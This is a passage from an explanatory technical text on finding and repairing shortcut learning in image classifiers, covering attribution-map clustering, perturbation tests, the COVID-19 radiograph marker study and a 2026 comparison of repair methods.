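*Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) describes three current packages for this work. One computes the maps, another groups them, and the third displays the groups beside the original images. The packages centre on LRP, some versions of which barely depend on the upper layers, but they also support SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. It makes sense to shrink or blur speckled maps before comparing them, because two maps of the same tag may otherwise share few bright pixels.

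Clustering compares images within one class, so it doesn't require a sound network for comparison. But if every image of a class has the shortcut, as every automobile did in Birchfield's training set, there may be only one group and no jump in the eigenvalues. The average map for each class can help here, since a fixed marker would appear in it as a bright spot. Neither approach is likely to find a shortcut that moves around the frame or covers the whole image, such as a blur. Many groups will also be harmless, so a person still has to decide which are suspicious.

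### Grouping activations and removing patches

For shortcuts without a fixed position, one can instead group images by the network's internal activations. In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) trained a small network on images of cats and dogs after adding a red patch to most cat images and a blue patch to most dog images. They clustered the activations in each of four layers and described each image by the sequence of clusters its activations fell into.

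Three sequences covered nearly all of 10,000 images. One contained 4,526 dogs and 52 cats, and 4,576 of these 4,578 images had a blue patch, so the grouping matched the patch's colour more closely than the animal. The few cats in this group are especially informative because what they share with the dogs is likely to be what the network uses. Kroeger and Bindschaedler knew each patch's colour, whereas a practitioner would have to notice it by looking at the images, which would be easy with patches this bright.

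In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) remove one of a vision transformer's 196 image patches at a time and record how far the probability of the correct class falls, which requires no gradients. They then divide the average or largest fall for patches outside the object's bounding box by the same measure for patches inside it. If the largest fall is 0.05 outside the box and 0.02 inside, the ratio is 2.5. A ratio above 1 suggests that the network relies on something other than the object.

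On ImageNet, the method drew attention to watermarks and background objects. It doesn't require a guess about the shortcut, but it needs a bounding box for every image and can't distinguish a shortcut inside the box from the object itself.

### Concepts that a gradient step adds or removes

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, May 2026) uses the network's mistakes to decide which patterns are suspicious. It starts from the idea that a missed waterbird still looks like a waterbird, so the image probably lacked a supporting shortcut, such as water in the background, whereas a shortcut was probably present when the network mistakes a landbird for a waterbird.

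The practitioner needs images with correct class labels but doesn't need labels for possible shortcuts. The method first takes the images that the network assigns to a class, cuts them into patches, and records each patch's activations in a late layer. It then breaks these activations down into about ten recurring patterns, called concepts, whose amounts in an image are never negative. A person can see what a concept represents by looking at the patches that strongly activate it.

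For every misclassified image, the method then takes one large gradient step that lowers the loss $L$ for the correct label $y$:

$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L(a, y)$$

Here $d$ is the step size. The step changes the activations but not the weights or pixels. A concept gets a high score if the step often switches it on in images the network missed and off in images the network wrongly assigned to the class. The score is the average of the two net proportions.

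Suppose the network misses 50 waterbirds, and a "sea" concept is active in 5 of them before the step and in 40 after it. The first proportion is 35 / 50, or 0.7. Suppose the network also mistakes 30 landbirds for waterbirds, and the sea concept is active in 27 of them before the step and in 6 after it. The second proportion is 21 / 30, also 0.7, so the concept scores 0.7. If a "feathers" concept goes from 35 to 40 in the missed waterbirds and from 12 to 9 in the mistaken landbirds, it scores only 0.1.

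This gradient avoids much of the trouble with pixel gradients. Vitry and colleagues take the activations from the last ReLU layer before the classifier's output layer, so the gradient doesn't pass back through the strides and pooling steps that create grid patterns. If only averaging and a weighted sum follow that layer, as in a standard ResNet, the gradient for two classes is simple. Up to a constant from the averaging,

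$$\nabla_a L = (1 - P_y)\,(w_{\text{other}} - w_y)$$

where $w_y$ and $w_{\text{other}}$ are the output weights for the correct and the other class. The step therefore has the same direction for every missed waterbird, and the opposite direction for every landbird mistaken for one. In this case the method is close to reading the output weights directly, with the concepts as a vocabulary and the mistakes showing which concepts were missing or unwanted.

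Vitry and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, a dataset in which 95% of the training images show waterbirds on water or landbirds on land. Concepts that scored above 0.55 were mostly background, and the team used 0.55 as the threshold for calling a concept a shortcut. Suppressing these concepts raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 45.9% to 63.8%, while suppressing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%. The flagged concepts therefore affected the network's mistakes.

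The results were less clear for CelebA, a set of portraits. The network had to recognise blond hair, and gender was the intended shortcut. The flagged concepts correlated only weakly with gender (0.16 on average, against 0.12 for the others) and seemed to represent the shape and length of hair. Vitry and colleagues suggest that because gender is spread over the whole face, a method based on small patches can't capture it as a single concept.

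The threshold also needs care, because Vitry and colleagues chose it using networks whose shortcuts they knew. They report that in tests on coloured digits, no concept from a network without the shortcut scored above 0.7, so false alarms between 0.55 and 0.7 are still possible. A real feature can also score highly. For example, if the network misses waterbirds because reeds hide their feet, the gradient step may switch on a concept for webbed feet.

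Above all, the method requires errors to examine. Birchfield's network was almost always right when the white square was present, so a practitioner with only marked images would have very few. When errors are this rare, Vitry and colleagues recommend using difficult test cases or images from a different source.

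## Confirming a suspicion by changing the input, and checking the repair

A cluster of maps with bright corners can make a practitioner suspect that a network relies on a hospital tag. Confirming it means finding out what the network does when the tag changes, and a gradient describes only very small changes. Suppose two networks both give an image a score of 2, and let $s$ be the amount by which someone brightens one patch of it:

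$$f(s) = 2 + s, \qquad g(s) = 2 + s - 2s^2$$

At $s = 0$ both scores are 2 and both derivatives are 1, so the two gradient maps are identical at this patch. A step of 0.01 changes the scores to 2.0100 and 2.0098. A step of 1, which brightens the patch fully, changes them to 3 and 1, so one network's score rises and the other's falls. The practitioner could not have predicted from the map which score would rise.

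### A limit on scores that add up

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that Integrated Gradients also has this problem, even though it collects gradients along a whole path. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of one pixel each, every pixel's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

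Suppose a user wants to know whether brightening one pixel slightly would raise or lower the output, and has to decide from the scores alone. Let the specificity be the user's lowest chance of answering correctly for any network whose output rises, and the sensitivity the lowest chance for any network whose output falls. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \leq 1$$

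A coin flip achieves 0.5 for each behaviour, and always answering "rises" achieves 1 for that behaviour and 0 for the other. Using the scores is therefore not guaranteed to do better than guessing. The same limit applies to any other pair of behaviours near the image, including "the output changes" and "the output stays the same", which someone who suspects a shortcut needs to tell apart.

The theorem requires a baseline that lies at least partly outside the range of pixel values in question, as a black baseline does for a bright pixel. It also requires that the network come from a family flexible enough to behave in either way within that range and to follow different straight lines outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size are flexible enough. The theorem does not apply if the user already knows that the network is linear.

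A one-pixel example shows how the proof works. The pixel has value 0.8 and the baseline is 0. The first function of the pixel's value $x$ is $x$ itself. The second rises linearly from 0 at $x = 0$ to 0.9 at $x = 0.7$, then falls as $1.6 - x$. Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 0.8 at the pixel's value, so any complete method gives the pixel a score of 0.8 for both. But brightening the pixel raises the first function's output and lowers the second's. Linearity extends the example to a full image, because a pixel gets the same score there if the output depends on that pixel alone.

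This is a worst case, and attribution might work better on trained networks. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range. They tested whether the attribution scores predicted the direction of the change in the network's output, or whether that change would be unusually large. On the three image datasets, none of the five methods, which included plain gradients and SmoothGrad, did much better than guessing. The test changed ten pixels per image, one at a time, so it doesn't show that a map cannot locate a tag covering hundreds of pixels.

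The theorem does not cover plain gradients, because they are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient reliably separates pixels that affect the output from pixels that don't if the change to the input is small enough. It can fail for larger changes, as the functions $f$ and $g$ above show.

Running the network on altered images escapes the theorem, which limits only what a user can conclude from attribution scores. Suppose the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of change in the pixel, the pixel can move by up to $\delta$, and the user wants to detect any effect of at least $\varepsilon$. Bilodeau and colleagues show that $n$ random queries never raise a false alarm, and detect a real effect with probability

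$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five queries give a 92% chance. For ten pixels that can vary independently, a chance above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries, and the number grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so searching a whole photograph this way is infeasible. A map is useful because it can suggest a specific change, such as removing the tag, that takes only one query per image to test.

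### Removing, inserting and swapping the signal

The simplest test is to remove the suspected signal from images that have it and record how far the class score falls. The practitioner should then insert the signal into images that lack it, because the two tests can disagree. For example, they can disagree if a network's score for "horse" is the larger of its evidence from the animal and its evidence from a tag, or if the score is the smaller of the two.

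| Image | Larger of the two | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Horse with tag | 1 | 1 |
| Horse, tag removed | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 0 |
| Car, tag inserted | 1 | 0 |

Both networks depend on the tag, but each test detects this in only one of them. Removing the tag exposes the second network, and inserting it into a picture of a car exposes the first.

Recording changes in the logit, or in the difference between two logits, is better than only counting changed predictions, because a confident prediction can lose most of its support without changing. The spurious score counts predictions that change after insertion, so it can miss a tag that contributes substantially to the logit without changing the prediction.

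Both tests also need a control, since altering any part of an image may change the score a little. The practitioner can make the same alteration in other places and compare the results. If removing a tag lowers the logit by 3 and removing a random patch of the same size typically lowers it by 2.8, removing the tag has little more effect than removing a typical patch.

A large effect shows that the network uses the signal, but the signal may still be a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that deletion tests also assign importance to suppressors. Before calling the tag a shortcut, the practitioner should count how often it appears in each class of the training data.

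The next test is to swap the signal between images of two classes, for example by giving each radiograph the other's tag. Both images still have a tag, so any effect comes from the type of tag, not its presence. The altered images also stay closer to the training data. Pasting can leave visible edges, though, so a good control is a swap between two images of the same class, which leaves similar edges without changing which class the tag supports.

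The last test uses images from another source, ideally one where the suspected signal has no connection with the label. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), a network trained to detect pneumonia in radiographs from two hospital systems had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those systems, but 0.815 on images from a third. Ranking patients only by how common pneumonia was in their hospital system gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set, so a network could have scored quite well by recognising the hospital and learning nothing about lungs.

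A drop in performance on outside data doesn't identify the cause, because patients, equipment and labelling practices can all differ between hospitals. In the pneumonia study, only three of the five comparisons showed a significant drop. Outside data is most informative when combined with the removal and swap tests, which isolate one signal.

### Images the network was never trained on

Removing something from a photograph means putting something else in its place, usually a grey rectangle. The training data probably contained no photographs with grey rectangles, so if the score falls, the network may have lost the signal it relied on, or it may be responding to the rectangle. The rectangle's colour can even reverse the test. Birchfield's network had learned that a white square in the corner means "automobile", so covering the corner with white would insert the shortcut.

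The result is more believable if the removal has a similar effect with several replacements, such as a blurred copy, the average colour and a patch from another image of the same class.

Remove-and-retrain, which Hooker and others introduced in 2019, deals with the problem differently, by retraining. In every training and test image, the tester deletes the pixels that a map ranks highest, then trains a new network on the altered training images. Because the new network was trained on images with deleted regions, their unfamiliarity can no longer explain a fall in accuracy. If accuracy does fall, the deleted pixels held information about the class that the remaining pixels could not replace.

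The result after retraining depends on the data and the new network, but the practitioner wants to know about the old one. Suppose two pixels both equal the label, and the original network uses only pixel 1, so a correct map highlights pixel 1. When the tester deletes that pixel and retrains, the new network uses pixel 2 and still gets everything right, which makes the correct map appear worthless. DiffROAR has the same weakness.

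The outline of the deleted region can also reveal the class. If the map traces a dog and the tester fills the traced area with grey, the new network can learn to recognise the grey dog shape, and accuracy then stays high even though the dog has been removed.

Retraining is therefore a poor way to confirm that a particular network uses a tag. It is better used afterwards, to measure how well a network could do the task if no training image contained the tag.

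### Chest X-rays and COVID-19

In 2020, many groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest radiographs with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way and investigated what they had learned.

In the usual training data, the 408 positive radiographs came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two collections therefore predicted the label perfectly, and a network could use it as a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues built a second dataset in which the positive and negative images came from the same region of Spain, which they expected to contain fewer shortcuts. They tested each network on new images from its own sources and on the other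 dataset.

| Training data | AUC, same sources | AUC, other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and websites, American hospital | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Spanish region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Guessing gives 0.5, so the networks in the top row lost about half of their advantage over guessing when tested on images from elsewhere. The supposedly safer data gave no better results. DeGrave and colleagues looked for other explanations, but they found the same drop in simpler networks and in networks tested with stricter labels, which counted a radiograph as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

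The drop suggested a shortcut without identifying it, so they drew maps using Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, in this case the negative training images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted laterality markers, the letters that show which side of the body is which, and arrows added to the published figures. Other bright areas included the image edges, the diaphragm and the shoulders. Radiologists do not normally look for COVID-19 in any of these places outside the lungs.

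Expected Gradients is complete and linear, so the impossibility theorem applies to it, and its maps could not establish whether the network relied on the laterality markers. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative radiograph and measured the effect in log odds, which are 0 when the network assigns both answers equal probability.

| Radiograph | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
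|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, given the negative marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Negative, given the positive marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | 0.0001% | 49.8% |

As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Judging from their significance values, none of these swaps lowered the positive radiograph's score by as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative radiograph's score by more. The network clearly used the markers, but it still classified the positive radiograph as positive with the wrong marker, so it must have had other evidence too.

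Some of that evidence was the position of the shoulders, which tended to be higher in the positive images. Moving the shoulders of a negative radiograph to the top corners raised its log odds from −11.24 to −4.77, significantly more than moving random patches did. The predicted probability of COVID-19 was still below 1%, so a signal can clearly affect the output in a test like this without deciding the prediction on its own.

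These figures describe individual radiographs. Random patches are an imperfect control for a marker because most contain no sharp white lettering. Swapping in a different marker from the same collection would have been a stricter control.

DeGrave and colleagues also trained generative networks to turn negative radiographs into convincing positive ones and vice versa. The networks changed the lungs, where real signs of the disease appear, but also added and removed markers and altered the image borders. The classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the new class. This confirms that the changes included what the classifiers relied on, but it can't show how much each change mattered because several were made at once.

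Good performance on outside data would not have ruled out shortcuts either. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at unfamiliar hospitals, with an AUC of at least 0.949. If either is related to the diagnosis at both the training hospitals and the unfamiliar ones, a network can use it as a shortcut at both without losing accuracy.

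Signals spread over the whole image are harder to swap. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, from 2023, tests the data for them instead. It uses networks that each detect a single property, such as contrast or sharpness, and checks whether they can separate positive radiographs from negative ones. They could do so for COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not for three collections curated by medical professionals. This shows that COVIDx contained a shortcut, but one would still have to change the contrast of some test images to find out whether a given network used it.

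### Three kinds of repair

The most direct repair is to change the data. The practitioner can crop the tag out of every image, or paste it at random into images of all classes so that it no longer predicts the class. Cropping removes only what the practitioner has noticed, so in the X-ray case it would have left the position of the shoulders. Collecting better images deals with more shortcuts at once. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases. Janizek adds that changing the architecture made little difference, while changing the data had a large effect.

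Another approach is to change what training rewards. Ross and others proposed in 2017 to penalise gradients in regions that an expert has marked as irrelevant. In its basic form, training minimises

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \sum_{i \in M} \Big(\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2$$

where $M$ is the set of forbidden pixels, $F$ is an output of the network, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The method needs a mask for the training images, so it suits a tag with a known position better than a blur.

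The third repair retrains only the last layer. It assumes that the earlier layers have learned to detect the real signal as well as the shortcut, and that the last layer merely gives the shortcut too much weight. Suppose the output is $3t + r$, where $t$ responds to the tag and $r$ to the lungs. The practitioner assembles a small set of images in which the tag is equally common in both classes and retrains the last layer on it. The tag no longer helps predict the class, so the weight on $t$ should shrink. If the earlier layers never learned $r$, the last layer has no lung signal to use instead.

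Vitry and colleagues suppressed the flagged concepts, which requires no retraining. On the CelebA portraits, this raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by up to 10.4 percentage points, even though those concepts matched gender only weakly.

### How a clean map can hide a working shortcut

After training with a gradient penalty, the forbidden region will normally be dark in the gradient map. This is weak evidence that the repair worked, because the training procedure optimised the same quantity that the map displays. Let $m$ be the brightness of the region where the tag appears, with $m = 0$ when the tag is absent and $m = 1$ when it is present. Suppose the network adds $5h(m)$ to the class logit, where

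$$h(m) = \max(0,\, 2m - 0.5) - \max(0,\, 2m - 1.5)$$

| Brightness $m$ | $h(m)$ | Derivative of $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no tag) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 (tag) | 1 | 0 |

Every training image has $m = 0$ or $m = 1$, and the derivative is 0 at both values, so the penalty is zero and the region is completely dark in every map. Yet inserting the tag still raises the logit by 5. This is saturation again, but here the penalty promotes it. The network can flatten the function at those two values without losing accuracy, but it might lose accuracy if it stopped using the tag.

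This artificial example shows that a classifier can rely fully on the tag even when the tag's region is dark, but it doesn't show how often penalised training ends this way. Integrated Gradients with a tag-free baseline would catch this case, because the path from 0 to 1 crosses the steep part and gives a score of 5. Inserting the tag and reading the logit gives the same number with less work.

A penalised network can also use the same information from another part of the image. If radiographs from one hospital have both a tag and an unusual border, a penalty on the tag's pixels still lets the network use the border to identify the hospital. Removing or inserting the tag will then have no effect, because the network no longer uses it. Only images from another source, or from the same hospital with the opposite diagnosis, would reveal that the output still depends on the hospital.

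### How well repairs worked in a 2026 comparison

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five repairs under difficult conditions. In most tests, they trained a ResNet-18 on 800 images and validated it on 200. In the "symmetric" versions of the data, the shortcut agreed with the label in 98% of images, which left only 8 training images and 2 validation images for each combination of class and shortcut that broke the pattern.

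The shortcuts were the brightness of the background behind a small square, the opacity of a watermark in a smile-detection task, gender in a hair-colour task, the colour cast of a hospital's tissue images, and the size of ovarian follicles. In the "asymmetric" versions, only one class was strongly associated with the shortcut. The follicle images kept their natural imbalance.

The repairs were:

- retraining the last layer on a balanced set
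- Group DRO, which gives more weight to whichever groups have the highest loss
- P-ClArC, which finds the direction in a layer's activations that corresponds to the shortcut and removes it
- RR-ClArC, which penalises the output's gradient along that direction
- CFKD, which edits images until the prediction changes, asks a teacher whether the true class has changed, and adds the image to the training set with its original label if it has not

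RR-ClArC most resembles the penalty that Ross and others proposed, but it acts on internal activations, so it can handle a shortcut that has no fixed position.

The table gives average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies for the four combinations of class and shortcut, in per cent.

| Data | No repair | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
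| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Hair colour, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Tissue, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

Without repair, the network for the squares scored 97.5% on its validation images, which contained the same shortcut as the training images. On balanced test images it did little better than guessing.

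CFKD had the best average in six of the nine tests, including one of the two that the table omits. Unlike the other methods, it had help from a teacher network, which was trained on balanced data and stood in for a human expert. Bender is also one of the method's developers. CFKD's successes were partial. On the symmetric smiling data, it averaged 79.6% but reached only 51.2% on the worst group, so the watermark was probably still influencing many predictions.

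The poor results for the last layer reflect the shortage of data more than a flaw in the idea. In most tests, Delzer and Bender had only 32 balanced images for it, all taken from the original training set. The network usually classified them perfectly already, which left almost no loss to learn from. With 372 images of follicles, the same repair raised accuracy by about ten points. The method's inventors recommend using images held back from the original training.

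All the repairs except CFKD also require knowing which images contain the shortcut. When Delzer and Bender tried to find out with SpRAy, the clustering of maps described earlier, they got usable labels for only five of the nine versions of the data, and consistently accurate ones only for the squares. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they had to pick out the groups by eye. Only 20% of the 30 images they assigned to one rare group of portraits belonged there. SpRAy sometimes found a different pattern, such as a black bar across some of the tissue images or the background colour of the portraits. Those discoveries would be useful to someone who hasn't identified a shortcut, but they didn't help to repair the one under study.

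RR-ClArC was particularly unreliable with labels from SpRAy. On the follicles, its accuracy was 79.8% with correct labels but 68.8% with SpRAy's, which is worse than no repair. Much of the trouble came from choosing among many versions of the repaired network. When a rare group has two validation images, one lucky prediction raises that group's accuracy by 50 points and the average over four groups by 12.5. Delzer and Bender found that the version with the best validation score sometimes did poorly on the test images.

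Swap and insertion tests can help when few validation images contain the unusual combination. If only two validation portraits combine a smile with a faint watermark, one can fade the watermark on a hundred others and measure how often the repaired network changes its answer. This works only for signals that are easy to edit, so it does not work for gender. If the repair used edited images, the test should also include images where the combination occurs naturally, because the network may have learned to ignore only the edited version of the signal.
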